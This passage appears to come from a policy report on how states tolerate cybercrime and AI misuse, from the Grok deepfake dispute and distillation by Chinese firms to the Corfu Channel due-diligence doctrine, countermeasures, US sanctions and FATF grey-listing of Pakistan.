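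The refusal to help France is more relevant to tolerance. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had declined, in a letter, to assist the French investigation. Sultan quotes the department as accusing France of trying to "entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding". Reuters could not verify the report at the time, and Paris prosecutors told the agency they knew of no such letter (CP24 (2026)). But an xAI official thanked the department for rejecting the request, so the letter probably exists.

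*French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity”* (Petrequin, 2026) reports that in March the prosecutors also alerted the Justice Department and the American financial regulator to a suspicion that someone had deliberately stirred up the deepfake scandal to raise the value of Musk's companies before a stock market listing. The alert probably made the case look more political to American officials, and it had little to do with helping the people in the pictures.

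Some of this conduct is a crime in the United States. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it illegal to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that lawyers usually read "intimate" as nude, so the law probably doesn't cover swimwear. Sexual images of children were already illegal long before the act. A refusal to help France therefore doesn't mean American officials consider the images harmless, and it doesn't show whether they are enforcing their own law against the people who make them.

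### Do these cases count as tolerance?

Passive tolerance requires a government that knows about the harm, could stop it and doesn't. China meets all three conditions if distillation is a harm. China knows about it because American officials raised the matter in person and the advisory names six companies. It already makes developers control what their models produce, so it could also order these six to stop buying from transfer stations. So far its officials have said only that they are open to acting against intellectual property theft.

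The American case is less clear. The US government knew about the images by January. The Constitution's protection of speech limits what it can order a platform to do, as it once limited action against the IRA's fundraisers. But it could prosecute people in the United States who publish illegal images and send France evidence about them. The reported letter suggests that it chose not to help France.

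A bigger difficulty is that the people who harmed foreigners with Grok were not necessarily in the United States. If a man in Leeds uses Grok to digitally undress a colleague, British police can arrest him without asking another government. Only the company is in the United States, and it is accused of running a careless product. Open-weight models raise a similar problem, but xAI has less excuse than their developers because it runs Grok itself and can refuse any request. X's changes in January show that it could at least reduce the number of images.

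The victims of Grok's images also included Americans, whereas Russian ransomware gangs spare Russians. Nothing suggests that American officials would have treated the images differently if all the victims had been American. They appear to be protecting an American company and a broad idea of free speech, and Americans bear some of the resulting harm.

### Whose idea of harm?

One way to decide which complaints count is to borrow a test from extradition law. Most extradition treaties require "dual criminality", meaning that a state has to hand over a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. By the same test, a government would count as tolerating misuse only if it ignored conduct that both it and the complaining state forbid.

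The test gives different results for different parts of each dispute. Sexual images of children clearly meet it, as does publishing nude deepfakes of adults without their consent. Denying the Holocaust does not, because it is legal in the United States. Nor does training a model on answers from a paid account, which is at most a breach of contract. Buying the accounts under false identities might meet the test, because fraud is also a crime in China.

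A government could try to escape the test by weakening its own laws, but if Russia legalized hacking foreigners, it would still be tolerating hackers. So it also matters whether the government punishes the same act when its own people are the victims, as Russia plainly does. On distillation China looks more consistent, at least in DeepSeek's case, because DeepSeek published R1 under a license that lets anyone distill it, including American companies. China loses little by being consistent while American models are ahead, and it might change its position if they fell behind.

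Some people will find this test too lenient. A woman in France whose photo has been altered is harmed just as much even though American law covers only nude images, and a company that spent billions on a model suffers a real loss if a competitor copies its capabilities cheaply. Both can fairly complain, but their complaint is about what another country permits. Governments ordinarily deal with that by regulating the service where it is sold, as Britain and the EU are trying to do, or by negotiating a common rule.

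If every such quarrel counted as tolerance, authoritarian governments would benefit most. China treats some of its critics abroad as criminals, and prosecutors say its ministries paid i-Soon to hack them. Beijing could call the United States a safe haven for these critics and claim the same right to retaliate that Washington claims over ransomware. France could say the same about Americans who deny the Holocaust. Accusations of tolerance would also carry less weight in the most serious cases. A government that shelters people who extort hospitals should not be able to point to a dispute over terms of service and reply that everyone tolerates something.

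In the Grok dispute, unlike the earlier cases, the host state threatens the government making the complaint. In the decision rule given earlier, this lowers p, the chance that others blame the host, because a government that expects tariffs or travel bans in return may keep quiet. Few countries can deter complaints this way, and the United States can do it better than most.

A target state can make such a refusal more informative by narrowing its request. France could send Washington a request that covers only sexual images of children and leaves out algorithms, share prices and the Holocaust. The United States could give Beijing the names of resellers who used stolen or invented identities and raise the general practice of distillation separately. A host government would find it much harder to call either request political, and if it still refused, it could fairly be said to tolerate the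 misuse.

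## The Corfu Channel case and the legal duty to prevent harm

A host state that refuses a narrow, well-documented request may be breaking international law as well as tolerating misuse. The main precedent is a case about sea mines. On October 22, 1946, four British warships sailed through the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the destroyer *Volage* struck another while towing the damaged ship. The explosions killed 44 men and injured 42. Three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 moored mines there. The navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945, so someone had laid the mines after that.

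Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, arguing that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto both ships a few days before the explosions. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the court found his evidence too weak to support such a grave charge, and nobody established who laid the mines. Albania still lost, because the judges concluded that it must have known about the mines and had warned no one.

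### How the court inferred what Albania knew

The court held that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knows of every unlawful act there, so Britain still had to prove that Albania knew about the mines. But the same control keeps a foreign victim from gathering evidence on the spot. The court therefore let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

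Some of this evidence came from Albania's behavior. Its government had insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and in May 1946 its coastal guns had fired at two British cruisers. An Albanian officer testified that lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the British found the minefield, Albania protested to the UN about the minesweepers but not about the mines, even though mines laid by a stranger would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece immediately set up an inquiry into the explosions, but Albania did not.

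The court also sent naval experts to find out what the lookouts could have seen. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the whole field would have taken at least two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts had a small motor ship sail without lights past one of the lookout posts. Observers at the post heard its engine from 1,800 metres and saw it clearly as it came closer. The experts considered it indisputable that lookouts keeping a normal watch would have noticed the minelayers.

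Even if someone had laid the mines only the night before, Albania had time to warn the British squadron. Lookouts reported the ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion. *Corfu Channel Case*, a journal note from the time, records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented. He thought a court should not condemn a state on probabilities. In December 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, but Albania refused, and the two countries did not settle until the 1990s.

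The court relied partly on a general rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Albania's lawyer had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it had known in time, so the judges had little reason to explore the limits of the rule. They left open whether a state is also responsible when it should have known but did not, how serious the harm must be, and what measures a government must take.

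The court's method of inferring knowledge is useful against states that tolerate cybercrime. Albania watched the channel closely, which made its claim of ignorance hard to believe. A government that closely monitors its internet is similarly hard to believe when it says it never noticed a ransomware gang. A government that angrily rejects an accusation but never investigates the crime behaves much as Albania did. Sometimes a state's knowledge doesn't have to be inferred. If the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team is right, China had the addresses and bank details of the North Korean banker in Shenyang.

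### Responsibility for an attack and for failing to stop it

A state can be responsible for a private group's attack as if its own officials had carried it out. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped plan their operations. The court did not attribute the contras' abuses of civilians to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was responsible only for its own acts, including arming the rebels.

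This test is hard to meet in hacking cases. If a Chinese ministry tells a contractor such as i-Soon to break into a particular network, the break-in counts as China's act because the contractor is following the state's instructions. If a police bureau only buys the stolen email afterwards, the theft itself probably doesn't count as China's act. In 1999 a UN criminal tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organized armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use it for state responsibility.

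In that 2007 case, *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the court did not attribute the massacre at Srebrenica to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention by failing to try to prevent it. The court awarded Bosnia no money for that failure, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre. A state whose hospital has been attacked could have similar trouble proving that an arrest would have prevented the damage.

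A government can also become responsible for an attack by adopting it. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the diplomats. After Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, the court treated it as Iran's own act. Governments that celebrate patriotic hackers therefore risk becoming responsible for their attacks, although a few admiring remarks after an attack has ended probably wouldn't be enough.

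### Whether the duty applies online

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts that involve information technology. Read literally, the norm hardly covers criminal gangs, because private groups usually can't commit a wrong under international law. To close this gap, the experts added in 2021 that a state should not permit non-state actors to commit such acts either. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the 2021 report counts a state as knowing if it is aware of the activity or another party has notified it in good faith. That report does not require states to monitor everything on their networks.

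The word "should" leaves open whether states are legally bound to act. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, lists France, Italy, Germany, Japan and Australia among the states that accept a binding duty. Denmark, Ireland, Costa Rica and the African Union also accept one. The guide lists Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada among those that treat due diligence as a voluntary norm. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to establish a general obligation. So when President Biden told President Putin that summer to act against gangs the Russian state had not directed, he was demanding something his own government did not consider legally required.

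The case for a binding duty starts from sovereignty. In the *Island of Palmas* case of 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber reasoned that a state's exclusive right to govern its territory obliges it to protect the rights of other states there. Russia doesn't let American police arrest hackers in Moscow, so if Russia had no duty to act, nobody could lawfully stop them. On this view, the rule in *Corfu Channel* covers any harmful use of territory, and states don't have to adopt it again for each new technology. The CCDCOE guide also takes this approach.

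Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, gives the main argument against this in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026). He writes that due diligence is a general baseline, but that its requirements have developed separately in each field and states have not agreed on them for cyberspace. Customary law depends on what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and the experts' choice of "should" suggests that some governments did not believe this. Jensen and the law professor Sean Watts also warned in 2017 that a binding duty could destabilize relations between states by giving them more occasions to retaliate.

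The argument from sovereignty seems stronger for a narrow duty to act on known, serious attacks. The holdouts seldom argue that a state may knowingly shelter people who attack hospitals, and the experts never meant their voluntary norms to replace existing law. But customary law can't easily bind several of the world's leading cyber powers against their stated view. These powers also have practical reasons to resist. For example, many attacks pass through servers in the United States, which would face repeated demands to stop them.

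Even the governments that accept a duty describe it differently. The following positions come from the CCDCOE guide.

| Government | What the state has to know | What harm counts |
|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | It knows or should have known | An internationally wrongful act |
| Australia (2020) | It is aware | An internationally wrongful act |
| Austria (2024) | It is or should be aware | A violation of another state's rights |
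| Costa Rica (2023) | It knows or should have known | Acts against another state's rights, including ransomware, and significant cross-border harm |
| Czech Republic (2024) | It is or should be aware | Serious adverse consequences, for example to health facilities |
| Denmark (2023) | It knowingly allows the use of its territory | Significant harm, not minor disruption |

Costa Rica's attention to ransomware is understandable, since it declared a national emergency in 2022 after the Conti gang attacked its government. China has said that no state "shall" knowingly let its territory be used for online activities that undermine "national security or interests". The word "shall" sounds binding, and "interests" is much broader than the "rights" in *Corfu Channel*. A government could use the word "interests" to demand that other states silence its critics abroad.

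Most of these governments agree that due diligence is an obligation of conduct, not result. A state has to make a reasonable effort, but it doesn't break the law if the effort fails. Austria judges the effort by what one could expect from an average "good government" acting in good faith. It would require every state to have at least minimal cyber capabilities and to inform the victim once it learns of an attack. The African Union stresses that poorer states can do less. These positions resemble Byman's treatment of states that try to stop terrorists and fail. The demand for minimal capabilities keeps a government from using self-imposed weakness as an excuse.

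### What the climate opinion changed

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said more about due diligence than it had in *Corfu Channel*. The court cites the rule from that 1949 case as part of the history of the duty to prevent environmental harm. It holds that states must use all means reasonably available to them, and that the standard becomes more demanding as harm becomes more likely or more serious. It also expects states to enforce their rules, not just pass them.

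Two parts of the opinion would be very important if they applied to cybercrime. The court accepted that many acts can together create a risk of significant harm even if each alone is trivial. A single romance scam would hardly reach Denmark's threshold, but annual losses of at least $88.3 billion, as UNODC estimates, easily would. The court also held that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private polluters. By analogy, a state might have to regulate companies that rent out servers or release AI models.

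Jensen warns against this analogy, although he sees no cause for alarm yet. The opinion is not binding and deals only with the environment. He argues that applying its standard online would require governments to monitor networks and interfere far more with private companies, and would probably prohibit operations such as Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. He also worries that states with little technology would struggle to comply, but this objection is weaker because the court expects less of states with fewer resources. The environmental setting is a more serious obstacle because the court relied on settled science about a risk to which every state contributes, and no comparable evidence shows how much harm comes from an unregulated server or model.

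The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that helps codify international law, is now trying to clarify what due diligence means in general. It took up the topic in 2025 and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, to lead the work. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, Ridings (2025) told European legal advisers that states had revived the *Corfu Channel* rule in their positions on cyberspace. She also listed questions that the climate opinion left unanswered, including which rights of other states trigger the duty and what a "stringent" standard adds to an ordinary one.

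The International Law Commission discussed the first report on due diligence in July 2026. One member cautioned against using environmental law as a template for all other areas of law (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026). The Commission's page *Due diligence in international law* listed the project as work in progress in May 2026, and governments will still have to decide whether they accept its results. Governments agreed on little about due diligence in an earlier forum, the UN's five-year working group on cybersecurity. Digital Watch reports that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed by how little a late draft from the group included on the subject.

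### A hospital attack across four states

Suppose a criminal gang in state A rents servers in state B to run an open-weight model from a company in state C. The gang uses the model to shut down a hospital in state D. Surgeons cancel operations, and ambulances have to drive to another city.

On these facts, none of the three other states is responsible for the attack itself. The gang works for its own profit, and no official in A chose the hospital or directed the break-in. Renting out servers in B and publishing a model in C do not give either government control over the gang. The conclusion about A would change if D found messages in which an intelligence officer in A told the gang to attack the hospital.

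The case against A for failing to act depends mostly on what A knew. If the gang is new, A may not have heard of it, and under *Corfu Channel* the gang's presence on A's territory does not by itself prove that A knew. If the gang has advertised for years and A's police have arrested its members only when they robbed local banks, a court could infer that A knew. D can improve its case by sending A the gang's names, addresses and payment records. The harm meets every threshold set by the positions in the table, although D would still have to show that closing a hospital violated its rights as a state. A could arrest the suspects, seize their equipment or at least open an investigation. If it refuses to do any of these, its conduct closely matches an example in Austria's position paper, in which a state breaks the law by refusing to investigate a gang that has encrypted a foreign ministry's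 files.

B is in a better position. Its government probably knows nothing about one customer of one hosting company, and the company's knowledge doesn't automatically count as the government's. Once D notifies it, B can have the company preserve its records and cut off the servers. The 2021 UN report covers attacks that pass through a state as well as those that begin there, so B can't excuse inaction by saying that the criminals live elsewhere. But it would meet its duty by acting promptly, even if the gang moved to another provider the next day. If B let a company keep renting servers to the gang after several such warnings, its position would start to resemble A's.

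The *Corfu Channel* rule barely applies to C. The gang downloaded a file and ran it on servers in B, so C had no attack within its territory to stop. C's government also didn't know about the gang. D's best argument would be that C should have required the company to test the model for dangerous uses before releasing it, much as the climate opinion requires states to regulate polluters. No court has extended the duty that far.

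The older case of the *Alabama* helps show what would make C responsible. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used to attack Union merchant ships. The American minister in London had warned the British government about the ship, but it acted too late to stop the ship from sailing. In 1872 arbitrators found that Britain had failed to use due diligence and awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other raiders. Britain had notice of a particular ship and its likely buyer. C would be in a comparable position if its company were about to deliver a specialized hacking model to a known gang, but not if the company had released a general-purpose model to the whole world. If the gang had used a service the company hosts, C could demand the account records and have the company close the account, so its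 duties would be much like B's.

### How automated detection affects what a state should know

AI systems can search network traffic and server records for signs of an attack much faster than human analysts. Oyarzábal argues that technological capability raises the objective standard for what a state should know. Austria's position likewise allows the standard to change with new technology. As detection becomes cheap and common, governments will find it harder to say that they couldn't have noticed an attack.

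An alert doesn't necessarily give a government knowledge of an attack, because most alerts can be false. Suppose a system examines 10 million connections a day, of which 100 belong to attacks, and flags 99 percent of the attacks and only 0.1 percent of the harmless connections. It would produce 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be real. A government that ignored one of the correct alerts wouldn't have known about the attack in any ordinary sense. But if D then reported an address that appeared in the same alerts, A could check its records within minutes and would have little excuse for doing nothing.

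The effect would differ among the three states. A is most exposed if it already monitors its citizens' communications, because it can hardly claim that a system able to find dissidents is unable to find extortionists. In B, the hosting company is more likely than the government to run the detection system. B could require such companies to report serious alerts, and it would then know more and therefore bear more responsibility. C gains little from detection, because the gang's requests never reach C.

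A duty that applies only when a government knows about the harm can encourage it not to look. Holding governments responsible for what they should have known reduces this incentive, but it could also push them toward mass surveillance. The Czech Republic and Costa Rica therefore reject any duty to monitor all online activity, and Austria adds that due diligence can't excuse violations of human rights. A reasonable compromise would require governments to staff an office that can receive warnings from abroad and act on them quickly. This would cost far less than monitoring every connection, and a state that ignored the warnings could not blame false alarms.

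### Countermeasures

If A has broken its duty, it must end the violation and make reparation to D for the harm. D probably can't get a judgment, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. Russia, China and the United States do not accept its general jurisdiction. D may instead take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that an injured state may use to make a wrongdoing state comply. D might suspend a trade or aviation agreement with A, or use its cyber forces to disable the gang's computers in A.

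The International Law Commission set out the usual rules for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Countermeasures must not involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, and should be reversible where possible. D generally has to ask A to comply and offer to negotiate first, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. D must end the countermeasures once A complies. Countermeasures can't be used as punishment, so an attack that is over would not justify them by itself, but A's continuing refusal to deal with the gang might.

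A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken international law. If B was cooperating, D could not disable servers there as a countermeasure, even if the gang was still using them. D would need B's consent, or would have to argue that it faced a grave and imminent danger that it could not avert any other way. If D has accused the wrong state, its countermeasure itself breaks the law.

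Whether due diligence is binding therefore affects how a targeted state may lawfully respond. Denmark states that a failure of due diligence may justify countermeasures, and the Czech Republic would treat a manifest failure as a wrongful act it could respond to. If norm 13(c) is only voluntary, A's inaction breaks no law, and D is limited to unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats and imposing many kinds of sanctions. Britain takes this view, but it may not need a countermeasure to justify disabling a server abroad, because it has argued since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty prohibits cyber operations below the level of unlawful intervention.

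Small states may also lack the means to pressure A by themselves. Estonia argued in 2019 that other states should be able to take countermeasures on the victim's behalf, but France rejected this the same year. The question matters most to countries like Costa Rica, which a ransomware gang could seriously harm but which have little leverage over a large host state.

### Force against an "unwilling or unable" state

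Some governments claim a right to go further and use force. The UN Charter prohibits force between states except with the Security Council's authorization or in self-defense against an armed attack. The United States and several of its allies argue that a state may also defend itself against a private group in another country if that country's government is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. The United States gave this reason for bombing the Islamic State in Syria in 2014 without the Syrian government's consent.

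Many lawyers and governments reject the claim. Mexico and Brazil, for example, have objected that it stretches the Charter's exception for self-defense. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's argument that it had acted in self-defense in Congo, partly because Uganda had not shown that Congo was responsible for the attacks by rebels based there. The court left open whether large-scale attacks by independent groups could justify self-defense.

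Even governments that accept the doctrine would have difficulty using it against most cybercrime, because extortion and fraud are not armed attacks. Some governments have said that a cyberattack could count as one if its effects resembled those of bombs or missiles. Closing one hospital for a week would probably fall short, although a government whose citizens had died as a result might disagree.

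The doctrine is dangerous because the state that wants to use force also decides whether the other government has done enough. In September 2002 Russia threatened to strike Chechen fighters in Georgia, citing self-defense and Georgia's failure to control its border. Georgia was weak, and Russia had its own ambitions there. Under the "unable" part of the doctrine, such states can be attacked even when they want to help, whereas the duty of due diligence excuses them if they have done what they reasonably could. In cyberspace the attacker may also have routed its traffic through hijacked devices, as QTFY did, so a state could mistake the source and launch a missile strike that can't be undone.

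The judges in *Corfu Channel* had already considered whether a victim state may enforce its rights on another state's territory. Britain had swept the mines in November 1946 without Albania's permission, and argued that it had to secure them as evidence before someone removed them. The International Court of Justice held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though it also found Albania responsible for the explosions. The judges feared that only the most powerful states could use a right to intervene in this way. A target state that hacks a foreign server to copy a gang's records before they disappear would be making almost the same argument as Britain.

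## Sanctions and lists of offending states

A target state can impose sanctions without touching anything on another state's territory, because it works through its own banks, borders and markets. On March 6, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, which threatens governments that tolerate cybercrime and online fraud. The text of the order, the White House's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens*, asserts that foreign regimes often give such crime "willing or tacit state support". It directs the Secretary of State to ensure that nations that "tolerate such predatory activity" face consequences, and gives five examples:

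- limits on foreign aid
- targeted sanctions
- visa restrictions
- trade penalties
- where appropriate, the immediate expulsion of complicit foreign officials and diplomats from the United States

A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Combats Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes*, partly blames a "lack of real consequences" for the success of the criminal networks. But the order doesn't define "tolerate", set a standard of proof or explain how a government could show that it had stopped. It called for an action plan by early July that would identify the criminal organizations responsible, but didn't call for a list of the states that shelter them.

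### Whom the order has reached

Between April and November 2026 the Treasury announced four rounds of sanctions against scam networks, mostly in Cambodia. Together they named 114 targets, all of them people or companies.

The April round of sanctions came closest to targeting a government, because its main target, Kok An, is a sitting Cambodian senator. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans*, he owns casinos and other buildings that house scam compounds, collects rent from the occupants and supplies uniformed guards. The department alleges that his political connections protected the scammers, but it sanctioned him for what his businesses did and named no ministry or other state body.

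The Treasury also relied on older powers. It listed Kok An under a 2015 order on malicious cyber activity. In the June round, described in the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*, it used a 2011 order on transnational criminal organizations to sanction nine people and 26 entities linked to the Prince Group. Executive Order 14390 made these cases a priority, but the Treasury could have brought them without it.

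In July the State Department announced visa restrictions on people "responsible for, or complicit in" cybercrime and on their immediate families. Smalley (2026), in *State Department imposes visa restrictions on foreign cyber scammers*, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio discussed scam centers with Cambodia's foreign minister that day. The policy could cover a corrupt minister, but only as an individual.

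No measure announced under the order by late November appears to have punished a government itself. This may be partly because Cambodia was already raiding compounds when Trump signed the order, so a penalty then would have hit a government that was starting to comply. The other tools also have limits, because the United States had less aid left to withhold after cutting most of it in 2025, and trade penalties on Cambodia would fall largely on garment workers. The threat of penalties may still have helped in private talks, but outsiders can't check that.

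### The terrorism list

The United States has kept a list of state sponsors of terrorism since 1979. The Secretary of State can list a government that has repeatedly supported international terrorism. Listing brings a ban on arms sales and most aid, tighter export controls and American opposition to World Bank loans. It also exposes the government to lawsuits by victims in American courts. To remove a country, the president must tell Congress either that its leadership and policies have fundamentally changed or that it has supported no terrorism for six months. In both cases, the listed government must also assure the United States that it will not support terrorism in the future.

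In 2004 Congress extended the definition of support to governments that knowingly tolerate terrorists' repeated use of their territory. Passive sponsors therefore meet the legal definition, but presidents have rarely wanted to list them.

Byman (2008), in *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, called it a flawed idea to use a "binary list", with each country either on it or off it. The list then consisted of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. By his account, Cuba and North Korea had done almost nothing to support terrorism for years, and the Bush administration itself called Sudan a "strong partner" against terrorism. The list omitted Pakistan, which supported both the Taliban and militants in Kashmir, and Yemen, which fought terrorists at home but was more lenient when they operated abroad. Both sometimes cooperated with Washington. Listing such partners would have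 ended much of that cooperation, but leaving them off meant they faced no penalty for the rest of their behavior. A country already on the list gained nothing from partial improvement.

Later events support his complaint. The United States removed North Korea from the list a few months later, during nuclear talks, and put it back in 2017. Sudan came off in 2020 after agreeing to pay $335 million to terrorism victims and to normalize relations with Israel. President Biden moved to take Cuba off in January 2025, and Trump reversed the decision within a week. A government watching these cases will conclude that its relations with Washington matter at least as much as what it does about terrorists.

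Byman wanted the United States and its allies to agree on a definition of sponsorship that covered failures to act, such as letting terrorists raise money. The United States could then publish a list of passive sponsors to embarrass them. If that failed, it would start with mostly symbolic penalties, such as travel bans on leaders, and move to heavier ones, each tied to a stated demand.

This would give partial offenders a reason to improve. However, Byman's categories include governments too weak to act, such as Lebanon's, whose army could not take on Hezbollah. Shaming Lebanon for that would accomplish little. Shaming also works only on governments that care about their reputations.

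### The proposal for "state sponsors of ransomware"

In June 2024 the US Senate's intelligence committee tried to extend the terrorism model to cybercrime. Section 513 of the committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), a bill that its chairman, Mark Warner, introduced, provided for designating "state sponsors of ransomware". According to the wording quoted in CyberScoop's *Intelligence bill would elevate ransomware to a terrorist threat*, the Secretary of State would designate any country whose government "has provided support for ransomware demand schemes", which included giving the people involved a safe haven. The president could then penalize the country as if it sponsored terrorism.

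The safe haven clause would have covered Russia without proof that an official had ordered an attack, but it also carried the main risk. Adam Maruyama, a former American counterterrorism official, told CyberScoop that punishing a whole country could be disproportionate if its government merely harbored criminals who attacked, for example, shops. He wanted to keep the label for threats to national security. James Lewis of CSIS called the ransomware part "kabuki" and pointed out that governments don't always know about the gangs. Maruyama and others also doubted that more sanctions would deter countries that were already heavily sanctioned. The bill's defenders thought the label would at least send a signal.

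Congress dropped the designation from the final act. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) keeps the two sections that were on either side of it. One covers hostile foreign cyber actors, and the other makes ransomware threats to critical infrastructure an intelligence priority. Both concern the gangs and how American agencies deal with them.

The next act, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, does not include the idea. It does call for a review of information about foreign governments that help people evade justice, a closely related subject, but the review carries no label or penalty.

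The Senate Intelligence Committee turned from ransomware to scams in its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May. The bill names eight "hostile foreign cyber actors", including the Prince Group, the payment company Huione and the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to report on any government ties that could make such groups harder to counter, and to publish the unclassified part, but it has no section on designating states. The report could do some of what Byman wanted from a list of passive sponsors by putting a government's ties to criminals on record without triggering automatic penalties.

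### How the grey list works

Byman thought the campaign against money laundering was a good precedent. Its main body is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 and which now has about 40 members. Its 40 recommendations on fighting money laundering and terrorist financing aren't legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

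Experts from other governments grade each country on how well its laws match the recommendations and how well its system achieves 11 outcomes in practice, such as depriving terrorists of money. A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF agrees on an action plan with its government and puts the country on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. Members review its progress three times a year. When the country has finished its plan, a team visits to check that the reforms are real, and the FATF then removes it from the list.

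The Financial Action Task Force's grey list carries no sanctions of its own. The task force also keeps a separate black list of countries and asks governments to apply stricter checks or countermeasures to them. Iran and North Korea were already on the black list when Myanmar was added in October 2022.

### Pakistan on the list, 2018 to 2022

Pakistan had already been on the grey list twice, from 2008 to 2010 and from 2012 to 2015. In February 2018 the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed listing it again because groups such as Lashkar-e-Taiba, which India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks that killed 166 people in Mumbai, were still raising money openly. The FATF decides by consensus, and in practice it takes about three objectors to stop a listing. China and Saudi Arabia reportedly withdrew their objections, which left only Turkey opposed. The listing took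 effect that June.

The action plan had 27 items, almost all about terrorist financing. Pakistan had to find and close illegal money-transfer businesses, control cash carried across its borders, freeze the assets of people on UN terrorism lists, and show that its courts convicted financiers and gave them serious sentences. The deadline was September 2019, but by that October Pakistan had largely dealt with only five items. It had completed 14 by February 2020, 21 by October 2020 and 26 by June 2021. The FATF then added a second plan of seven items on money laundering. Pakistan finished both plans, and the FATF removed the country from its grey list in October 2022.

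Pakistan's laws changed most. In 2020 its parliament passed more than a dozen bills connected to the list, some over the opposition's protests. A regional evaluation published in 2019 had found Pakistan compliant or largely compliant with 10 of the 40 recommendations. By the time it left the list, the figure was 38.

Pakistan also took over hundreds of schools, clinics and seminaries connected to banned groups, and prosecuted people it had long left alone. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing, and later sentences added decades to his prison term. Pakistani officials had said that Sajid Mir, whom Western governments suspect of directing the Mumbai attackers by phone, was dead. The list is probably why a Pakistani court nonetheless convicted him and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The sentence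 became known in 2022, while the FATF was considering whether Pakistan had completed its action plan.

Pakistan convicted Saeed and Mir on terrorism-financing charges but has still not convicted anyone of planning the Mumbai attacks. Masood Azhar, who founded another group that attacks India, was never tried. Pakistan said he was in Afghanistan, and the Taliban denied it. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to join a neutral inquiry. The attack does not prove that Pakistan resumed its old policy. But the FATF could never have certified that Pakistan had given that policy up, because its action plan covered the groups' finances and leaders, not whether the army still found the groups useful.

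Pakistani officials have always said that India used the list as a political weapon. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, strengthened their case in 2021 when he told members of his party that Pakistan was on the list because of India's efforts. Rivals did lobby for the listing, but the groups were also raising money.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. In 2019 Pakistan's foreign minister put it at $10 billion a year. The Pakistani research group Tabadlab estimated in 2021 that grey-listing had cost the country $38 billion in output between 2008 and 2019, a period that includes both earlier listings. A 2021 IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was listed. That average can't be a good guide to Pakistan's case, because it would imply a loss of more than $20 billion a year, many times the foreign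 direct investment the country was receiving. Pakistan also entered a balance-of-payments crisis in 2018 for other reasons, and in 2021, while still on the list, it sold $2.5 billion in bonds abroad and received record remittances. The listing probably did substantial damage, but nobody has measured it well. Some of the damage fell on charities with no connection to militants, which faced new registration rules and closer scrutiny of their foreign money.

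### Why listing moves governments

The political scientist Julia Morse has done the best-known research on this question, in a 2019 article in the journal *International Organization* and in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). She argues that banks enforce the FATF's list, so the FATF never has to order a penalty. Foreign banks treat the list as a warning about risk, so they lend less to the listed country or demand more paperwork. The country's own banks then lose business and press their government to pass the necessary laws.

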